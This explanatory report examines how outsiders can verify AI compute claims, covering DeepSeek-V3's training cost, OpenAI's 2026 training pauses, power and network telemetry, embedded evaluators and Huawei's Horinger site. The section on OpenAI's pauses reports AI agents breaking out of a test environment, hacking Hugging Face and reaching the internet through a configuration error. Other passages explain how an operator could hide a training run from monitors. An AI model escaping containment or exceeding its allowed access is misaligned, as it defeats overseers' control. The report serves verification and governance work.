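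Behind-the-meter power causes the largest error because it may never appear in the record. If a gas generator supplied 20 MW to the example site in addition to the 120 MW on the grid meter, the IT load would be 104 to 117 MW, and 12 to 35 MW of it would be unexplained, enough for up to about 16,000 chips. A checker who didn't know about the generator would still calculate an unexplained load of −3 to 18 MW and might accept the telemetry as complete.

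Grid records for New Albany would also omit the four tents running in August 2026, which have about 103 MW of IT power by Epoch AI's figures. Cleanview expects Meta to connect the tents to the grid after its ten-year power agreement with the pipeline company Williams ends. The campus's grid load would then jump even if Meta had added no chips.

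## DeepSeek's training bill and OpenAI's training pauses: claims about use

A checker who has worked out how much of a site's electricity reaches AI chips still doesn't know what the chips are doing. Two companies have made prominent claims about how they used theirs. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported how little computing it had needed to train a leading model. In August and September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped some of its training for safety reasons. Outsiders can partly test DeepSeek's claim by arithmetic, because DeepSeek published the model. OpenAI claims that certain work did not happen, and nobody has publicly compared that claim with the company's telemetry.

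### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2.788 million chip-hours

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.576 million. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million hours. Adapting the model to longer documents took 119,000, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant, took 5,000.

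DeepSeek reports using a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would take 54 days to supply the chip-hours it reports for pre-training. This fits its statement that pre-training took less than two months, but all these numbers come from the same document, so the match shows only that they are consistent with each other.

The size of the model allows a better test. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token (a word or part of a word). DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Each active parameter needs about six operations per token: two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. The total is:

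6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.29 × 10^24 operations

The 2.664 million chip-hours are 9.59 billion chip-seconds, so each chip must have averaged:

3.29 × 10^24 ÷ (9.59 × 10^9) ≈ 343 trillion operations per second

An H800 has the same peak speed as an H100, so this is about 17% of its 8-bit peak. The claim is plausible. Even at full utilisation, the chips would have needed about 461,000 hours, and DeepSeek claims almost six times that. DeepSeek also did part of the work in 16-bit arithmetic, which has half the peak speed, so a fairly low percentage is expected. The test is not very sensitive, though. If the run had taken twice as many hours, the chips would have averaged about 9% of peak, which is poor but possible.

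Outsiders can check one of the three inputs, the number of active parameters. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) adds up the parameters layer by layer from the published design and also reaches a total of 671 billion. The same breakdown supports the figure of 37 billion active parameters. In most of the 61 layers, a token passes through an attention block of 187 million parameters and nine of the layer's 257 "experts", which have 44 million parameters each. That is about 585 million per layer, or 36.6 billion for the whole model once the output stage is included. DeepSeek is the only source for the number of training tokens and chip-hours, because nobody can work these out from the finished model.

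### What the $5.6 million left out

In January 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100 generation and that its servers had cost about $1.6 billion. The estimate had not been checked against telemetry or a legal filing. Even if it is correct, it is compatible with DeepSeek's $5.6 million claim, though critics cited such figures as proof that the claim was false. The 2,048 chips would be about 4% of that fleet, and the run would have used 0.6% of the hours that 50,000 chips can supply in a year. The rest could have gone to experiments, other models and customers.

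To refute the claim, a critic would need evidence of what the chips did during the weeks of the run. Outside sources are unlikely to provide it for a job this small. At about 1.27 kW per chip, the cluster needed 2.6 MW of IT power, roughly a fortieth of the power of one building at Abilene.

The $5.6 million is the price of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek said this amount excludes "prior research and ablation experiments", in which developers change one part of a design to see what it contributes. It also excludes salaries and the cost of owning the machines. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, which is for newer equipment, a 2.6 MW cluster would cost about $99 million.

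During post-training, DeepSeek used data from its R1 models to help teach V3 to reason. The cost table also has no separate entry for producing this data, a step that a developer would have to count under the European Commission's guidelines.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek later put R1's own training at about 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 rate. R1 started from V3's base model, the version before post-training. The figure excludes the computing used to train that base model, which was about 95% of the combined total. DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned older A100 chips and had used them for early experiments, a kind of work that its headline cost for V3 excluded.

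In early 2025 DeepSeek reported that it had used an average of about 1,800 H800s over one day to serve V3 and R1 to users. At night, when demand fell, it moved some of those machines to research and training. A satellite image or a lease would not show which of these uses the machines were put to.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The Commission's guidelines let developers estimate compute with either the hardware formula (chips × time × peak speed × utilisation) or a count of the operations that the model's architecture needs, like the calculation for V3. Either way, the estimate should be within 30% of the true total.

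An outsider can't use the two methods to check each other unless the developer discloses the utilisation. The 17% figure for DeepSeek came from the architecture estimate, so putting it into the hardware formula would only reproduce that estimate. Assuming 35% instead gives 6.6 × 10^24 operations at the 8-bit peak speed, or 3.3 × 10^24 at the 16-bit peak speed. The 16-bit result matches the architecture estimate only because the assumed utilisation happens to produce that number. The choice of number format changes the result by a factor of two, far more than the Commission's margin.

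An analyst using the architecture method who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times too many. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, so this mistake would move DeepSeek-V3 from a third of the threshold to six times the threshold. An error of 30% would not move V3 across the threshold, but with the same error, a model estimated at 8 × 10^24 operations could actually be slightly above it.

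### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI's training pauses came after its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated software environments for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Most of what followed concerned reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards good results.

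The table draws on three accounts. The most detailed is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, is about its newest model, GPT-6 Astra. The third is Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

| Period | What OpenAI stopped | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
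| Immediately after the incident | Use of frontier models in research clusters, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Workloads that it cleared one by one |
| Two weeks | RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Other research and customer products |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Still in force on 1 September | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run |

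This is much narrower than a halt to all training. OpenAI did not say in either post that pre-training stopped, so it could have pre-trained another model throughout August without contradicting its statements. The wording in the later post is also weaker, referring to "certain frontier training", including some for Astra. OpenAI described the two-week pause only after it ended, so nobody outside the company could have checked it while it was happening.

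In September OpenAI stopped work again after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, describes a pause in training the latest models and quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI had also halted evaluation of its most capable models.

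Reports disagree on when the pause began. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI decided on the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on 20 September. OpenAI may have stopped some work on the 20th and more on the 25th. NDTV dates the model's internet access to 2 September, which may be a misprint for the 20th.

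OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On these dates, the public learned of the pause five days after it began and of the restart 22 days after it happened. Anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for three weeks in October that training was still paused.

The closest thing to an outside check concerned security. The day before the announcement, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes. Their review didn't cover whether the chips had stopped training.

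### Why ordinary outside evidence misses a pause

Satellite images would show the same buildings and chillers during a training pause. A thermal image could show less heat, but only if the chips were idle. A lease would not change, since the customer normally owes the rent whatever it does with the chips.

Monthly power data could in principle reveal a pause, but the effect may be small. The table shows average IT power over a 30-day month for a hypothetical site that uses 100 MW for IT equipment when all its chips are training, if the company stops some of that training for the last 11 days. It assumes that idle chips use 20% as much power as chips in training, and that chips serving customers use 70%.

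| What the chips did during the pause | All chips were on the paused job | A quarter were |
|---|---|---|
| Sat idle | 71 MW | 93 MW |
| Served customers | 89 MW | 97 MW |
| Trained another model | 100 MW | 100 MW |

Even the largest drop leaves the site within 60–80% of capacity, the range Epoch AI considers typical. Maintenance or a month of low customer demand could cause the same drop. A company short of computing power has a strong reason to reuse its chips, and OpenAI says smaller training runs and evaluations continued while its largest run was paused.

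The new safeguards also use computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the inference (running the models) it covers. A site that returned to its old power level after the pause could therefore be doing less training than before.

### What faster power readings can show

In a large training job, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then exchange results before starting the next step, so their power use rises and falls together. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes swings of tens or even hundreds of megawatts, visible even at the utility connection. Oracle runs such clusters for customers, so this is an operator's own account.

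Chips that serve users, by contrast, switch rapidly between three states, according to *From Servers to Sites*: heavy computation while a model processes a request, lower power while it generates the answer, and idling. Users send requests at different times, so many of these changes cancel out across a site.

Suppose that 10,000 servers each vary by 1 kW. If they move together, the site's load varies by 10 MW. If they move independently, the typical variation is:

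1 kW × √10,000 = 100 kW

This is a hundred times smaller. Real servers are not fully independent, because demand rises and falls over the day, but those changes take hours, whereas a training step may take seconds.

To record steps that repeat every two seconds, the meter must take more than one reading a second, but a common telemetry default is one every ten seconds. *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* provides five or ten readings a second for training and inference on a US research supercomputer. Its profiles for whole facilities come from a model, however, so they can't show how well the method works at a real site with hundreds of megawatts of load.

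There is better evidence for single chips. In one set of experiments, researchers used the power, temperature and utilisation readings that GPUs report to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, on nine types of chip. Even so, if the error rate were 1.8% in an inspection of 10,000 samples of ordinary inference, the checker would mistake 180 of them for training. The readings also come from the chips themselves, so an operator hiding a training run could falsify them.

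An operator can hide the rhythm without tampering with any meter, and may do so for innocent reasons. Sudden swings in power draw strain transformers and can destabilise the grid, so Oracle is trying to smooth them. BTW Media's *AI workload volatility raises data centre power waste*, a second-hand summary of a trade report, describes operators filling the dips with useful secondary jobs or with dummy work that only burns power. Batteries can also smooth the swings. A strong rhythm is still good evidence that a large synchronised job is running, but the lack of one doesn't reliably indicate a pause.

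Even a clear rhythm doesn't identify the model. At a site that runs several companies' jobs, the rhythm could come from another customer's job. At OpenAI's own clusters in late August, it could have come from one of the smaller runs that the company openly continued.

RL makes classification harder because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, which uses chips in the same way as serving customers. A classifier could label that part of an RL run as inference. OpenAI's August pause was specifically about RL, so a test that separates pre-training from serving customers might not have detected a violation.

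In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart are pessimistic about classifying work from power readings when a government is trying to hide something. They think the method could become feasible if the operator gives inspectors temporary access to its code. The inspectors could then record power readings from known jobs on those same machines for comparison.

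### Network records, repeated work and job logs

Network traffic distinguishes some kinds of work more clearly than power use does. When copies of a model train together on different groups of chips, the groups must keep exchanging parameter updates. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, one full set of updates in 16-bit format is about 1,250 GB, as large as the model itself. By comparison, a million tokens of text a second, at four bytes each, is only 4 MB a second.

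Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training, not just detect it. An inspector would let groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves but allow only a slow connection to the outside. At 1 GB a second, an exchange of 1,250 GB would take about 21 minutes, far too long for an ordinary training step, while text could pass freely. Developers could respond by compressing the updates or exchanging them less often. RL may also be less affected than pre-training, because chips that only attempt tasks need a new copy of the model only occasionally.

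Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that would copy the data passing between chips and compare it with the work the operator has declared. Some versions could be added to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware. Nobody has yet worked out how to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

An inspector can also repeat some of the work. The operator saves copies of the model during training, along with the code and data used between one copy and the next. The inspector picks a few of these intervals at random, reruns them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and checks that the results match. This can confirm that a declared job was real and show how much computing it needed. The trusted clusters still have to be built, and an operator might design code or data to deceive the inspector.

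Inspectors can't directly prove a pause by repeating a job, because there is no job to repeat. They would instead have to account for all other work on the chips, and even a small gap could hide a large run. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips pauses training for 11 days, during which the chips can supply 26.4 million chip-hours. If inspectors verify 90% of these, the remaining 2.64 million are almost as many as the H800 hours DeepSeek reported for pre-training V3, and most large sites have newer chips that are faster than H800s.

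Job logs are the most direct evidence of how chips were used. They record which job ran on which chips, when it started and stopped, and usually who submitted it. A log would have shown whether OpenAI's largest RL run really stopped and whether something similar started under another name. But the operator writes the log, so inspectors need to compare it with evidence that is harder to falsify consistently, such as power readings, network traffic, the dates of saved models and interviews with staff. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the log each day would stop a company from secretly rewriting it later, but not from entering false information to begin with.

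All these records reveal more than whether training has stopped. A precise power trace can show how long each training step takes, and a job log can show how many chips a company devotes to an unreleased product. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the commercially sensitive material that the company won't publish. Anthropic's solution is to show this material to outsiders who work inside the company and publish their conclusions.

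### Resident evaluators

AI companies call these people embedded evaluators or assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, this kind of access would let evaluators observe training and speak with staff, which is what someone checking a pause would need. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the companies set its terms.

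OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as independent evaluations of its models' alignment (whether they behave as intended), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. None of the groups' stated tasks includes checking how OpenAI uses its chips or whether it paused training.

| Group | Task at OpenAI | Possible use in checking a pause |
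|---|---|---|
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in the largest RL run so far | Saved models and monitoring records could show when that run was active |
| Apollo Research | Test whether models could subvert their developers' intentions | Training records and interviews could mention an interruption |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inside of models during training | Could show activity in the runs it studies |
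| Transluce | Review tests of the models' behaviour after training | Little |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the groups' announcements describe the groups' tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms for METR, which can examine saved models, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from the selected run. If that run was in progress in September, a gap in its records from 20 September to 1 October would support OpenAI's account. But METR would still need the logs for all other chips to rule out a similar run elsewhere.

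The projects are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. OpenAI announced the projects about six weeks after its September pause ended, so the evaluators can study that pause only from whatever records OpenAI has kept.

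Critics consider the access too limited. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted engineer who knew of a training run hidden during a pause therefore couldn't discuss it with Apollo in any detail without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

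The rules on publication are more favourable to the evaluators, though they still leave gaps. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

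Under terms like these, an evaluator who had seen complete job logs could report that OpenAI ran no frontier RL training between two dates. Even if the public never saw the logs, it would have the conclusion of someone who had checked the claim against telemetry. No outside source has yet provided such telemetry for DeepSeek's run or OpenAI's pauses.

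## Huawei's Horinger data centre: places with few public records

Resident evaluators need the operator's permission to enter a site, and outsiders can read permits and prospectuses only where a government makes companies publish them. Both kinds of access are limited at Horinger, a district of Inner Mongolia in northern China where the technology company Huawei runs a large AI data centre. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated for Epoch AI that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents of working capacity, about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. Nobody has publicly compared that estimate with Huawei's telemetry.

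### Evidence in place of permits

The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, so floor area doesn't show which ones hold AI chips. Cooling equipment is a better guide, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average. In the North zone, Cottier and Bye could see three cooling towers and several small chillers on one building and no cooling equipment on another, so they left that zone out of the estimate. Four buildings in the other zones have dense cooling, and the cooling model that Epoch AI used at Abilene puts their IT power at 286 MW.

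| Question | Typical source at a US site | Evidence at Horinger | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much power can the buildings use? | Permits and company filings | Type, size and number of cooling units | Often wrong by tens of per cent |
| Are they running? | Earnings calls | Moving fans, water vapour, parked cars | Doesn't show how much computing is under way |
| How full are the racks? | Billing figures | Reported occupancy of about 76% across the district | Huawei's buildings may differ |
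| Which chips do they hold? | Prospectuses and announcements | Estimates of what Huawei sold four months earlier | Huawei may not have used a typical mix |

Satellite images can show whether a data centre's cooling fans are turning. The camera records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured ghosts in the image. Epoch AI saw these at all three buildings it considers operational. They are good evidence that the cooling was on, but a commissioning test with electric heaters could produce the same picture.

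### From 286 MW to 81,000 H100-equivalents

Cottier and Bye's 286 MW is an upper limit. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the database entry for the site, lists 170 MW of IT power in use. Epoch AI multiplies the cooling-based figure by the 76% occupancy rate, which leaves about 216 MW, and then excludes Building 2, which it doesn't expect to open until December 2026. Quoting 286 MW as running capacity would overstate Epoch AI's estimate by 68%.

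Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chip models it was selling about four months before the building opened. From this they estimated that the site has 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Based on Huawei's disclosures, a 910C is equivalent to about 0.76 H100s.

The 90% interval for the result is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Under the log-normal model used for Abilene, the cooling estimate alone would give a 90% interval of about 53,000 to 124,000. The rest of the uncertainty presumably comes from the occupancy rate and the choice of chips.

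Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI checked its power estimate against a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. Both are within about 20% of 286 MW, but a substation has to supply the whole facility. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 286 MW of IT equipment would need 400 MW, more than the substation could supply, while the 216 MW estimated for partly filled racks would need 302 MW. The substation's capacity supports the lower estimate only if the 304 MW is facility power and the substation serves just these four buildings. The article doesn't establish either point.

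### What Huawei and the authorities have said

Around 23 September 2026, the local government announced that the "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 was done. This was about three and a half months after the 7 June image from which Epoch AI had judged the building structurally complete. The notice also covers only the building, and Epoch AI allows another three months for Huawei to install the servers.

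Huawei's documents mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models, which supports the view that much of the campus is for AI. Building 6 can reportedly hold 100,000 AI chips, but Epoch AI applies the same 76% to that figure and doesn't expect the building to open until February 2028.

Global Times' *A glimpse of Horinger data center cluster in N China* (2023), a photo caption in Chinese state media, gives a much larger number, a capacity of about 950,000 servers. The figure covers the whole Horinger cluster, including a China Telecom site, and doesn't distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones. An analyst who mistook this figure for a count of 910C chips at Huawei's campus would get about 720,000 H100-equivalents, nine times Epoch AI's estimate.

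### How far one site can speak for China

The comparison with Colossus 2 is fairly safe, because even at the top of its range Horinger would have about 13% of the American site's capacity. That figure includes the third phase at Colossus 2, which SpaceX's prospectus described only as expected. Horinger would have about 15% of the capacity of the two clusters that SpaceX reported as finished, or 25% at the top of its range.

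Horinger may not be China's largest site, however. Cottier and Bye searched the country's main data centre hubs and found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more than Horinger. It lists ByteDance, which owns TikTok, only as a possible owner of the chips.

Xataka concludes that China is short of chips rather than electricity. Horinger fits that view, since it has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene. But Epoch AI inferred Horinger's chips from Huawei's sales, so the low ratio is partly an assumption. Supply data are better evidence of a national shortage. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory to work quickly, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times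 as much in 2028.

Estimates of China's total AI compute vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two from April 2026. One author counted chips and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI services need and got 2.8 million. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished, but the close agreement is weak evidence because the second estimate depends on a guess that 20% of the chips are working at any moment. A guess of 10% would give about 5.6 million, and 30% about 1.9 million.

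The official total is also hard to interpret. Inc. Russia reports a figure of 1,882 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) from China's industry ministry but doesn't give the number format. That is about 950,000 H100-equivalents if the ministry counted 8-bit operations and 1.9 million if it counted 16-bit ones. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total at 4.6 million, according to ServerNews, but it includes chips outside China that Chinese companies rent over the internet, which photographs of Chinese sites would not show. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that these rented chips make up about a fifth of China's supply.

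### Chip sales as the denominator

To check a claim that a country or company has declared all its computing, an inspector must also account for chips at sites nobody has found. The usual method starts with the number of chips that manufacturers have sold:

Coverage = compute at known sites ÷ compute of all chips sold and installed

This is how Epoch AI arrived at its coverage figure of 46% on 3 December 2026. Coverage has grown considerably since *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, whose 2025 dataset captured 10–20% of existing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for September 2026, so the rise since then is too small to mean much.

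If the known sites have 19.6 GW and the missing sites use the same power per unit of computing, the missing sites have about 23 GW. The range is 5 GW (at 79% coverage) to 46 GW (at 30%) across Epoch AI's 90% interval. Most of the missing computing is probably not secret, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later and leaves out many older and smaller ones that their owners would readily declare.

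Errors in the sales count can push the coverage figure either way.

| Source of error | Effect on the count of working chips | Effect on coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Chips still in warehouses | Too high | Looks too low |
| Installation slower than assumed | Too high | Looks too low |
| Broken or retired chips left in the count | Too high | Looks too low |
| Sales by smaller manufacturers left out | Too low | Looks too high |
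| Resale | Right in total but with the wrong owner, or too high if both sales count | None, or looks too low |
| Smuggling | Right in total, but in the wrong country | None worldwide, but wrong for each country |

The installation delay can matter a great deal in a growing market. If chip sales double every year and installation takes three months longer than an analyst assumes, the number of working chips is 16% lower than estimated, and coverage rises from 46% to 55%. Omitted manufacturers are probably a smaller problem, since Epoch AI covers the five largest and doubts that adding others, such as Cerebras and Intel, would change its results much.

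SemiAnalysis also estimated Huawei's shipments, at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Subtracting these from Epoch AI's total of about 1.5 million by March 2026 leaves roughly 195,000 for the first quarter of that year, close to the quarterly average for 2025. The two groups may have used some of the same supply-chain information, and SemiAnalysis made its 2025 estimate before the year ended.

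### Chips without a named owner

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, used Epoch AI's data to ask how many chips could be outside an international agreement. They could match 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to a named owning company. The other 4.5 million include 1.12 million attributed to China and 3.36 million belonging to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

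Chips are much easier to trace to an owner than to a location. The same data matched 78% of the chips to a company, but an earlier edition of Epoch AI's site database had located only 15% of them. A company known to own a million chips could leave a building off its declaration, and the ownership data would not show which one.

Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is very loose, because a million H100s in one place would need about 1.3 GW of IT power, more than Colossus 2. An operator hiding that many chips would do better to divide them among about 140 sites of 9 MW each.

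### Why small sites are hard to find

Sites of that size are just below the 10 MW threshold at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable. They base this threshold on the way large buildings get rid of heat.

| Capacity | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | What else looks like it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Few buildings of that size |
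| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have similar units |

There are also more places to check when smaller data centres are included. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Electricity records don't solve this problem, even if the utility cooperates, because bitcoin mines, telephone exchanges and refrigerated warehouses have the same unusually steady load as data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about 0.1 MW.

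The evidence for the 10 MW threshold is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Those four ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW, so they are little help in judging whether the classifier would detect an 8 MW site. An intelligence agency might do better than a public classifier.

Deliberate hiding could also prevent the detection of much larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes Horinger. Less efficient chips are harder to hide because they need more power for the same computing capacity. Horinger needs about 170 MW of IT power, but would need only about 65 MW with chips as efficient as Abilene's. By the same ratios, a 10 MW site could hold about 12,400 H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips but only about 4,800 of Huawei's.

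Whether the gap matters depends on what an agreement prohibits. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 35% utilisation, a 1 MW site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lowest limit in about 17 days, while a 10 MW site would need more than four and a half years to reach the highest. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit but would miss many of the sites that could exceed a low one.

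### Tracking data centres or tracking chips

Epoch AI argues that tracking data centres can start now and needs no cooperation from the operator, since large cooling equipment is hard to hide. The method also covers chips that manufacturers sold years ago, wherever they ended up.

Koopmanschap and Barten reply that finding hidden sites is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as violations require less computing. New designs could weaken the method at large sites too. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus* describes Galaxy, a campus in Inner Mongolia whose cooling system lacks the usual central chiller plant. SemiAnalysis visited Galaxy in September 2026. A visit can reveal more than an image but requires the owner's permission.

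Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about following each new chip from the factory to a monitored building. This method doesn't depend on the size of the building, and only a few companies make the essential parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. If a factory refuses to cooperate, the agreement's members could require it to stop production.

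The strongest objection to tracking chips at TSMC is that it would miss Huawei's chips, which SMIC makes in large numbers in China, so China's government would have to allow monitoring at SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that tracking works and don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. They accept that smugglers could also divert chips in transit, but argue that tracking still wouldn't fail at any particular cluster size.

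Tracking also comes too late for the 20.2 million chips already made. Koopmanschap and Barten would have members declare their existing chips when they join, followed by a search for any they left out. If every new chip then went to a monitored building, the search would not have to be repeated for later production. The sales count is useful for both tracking and the search because it shows roughly how many chips the search still has to find.

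A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 takes a third approach, tracking customers. It requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing, according to ChinaTalk. That many H100s need about 1 MW of IT power, far below the size that satellites reliably detect. Enforcement will depend mainly on whether data centres answer questions about their customers truthfully, and the rule treats those that don't answer as potential violators.
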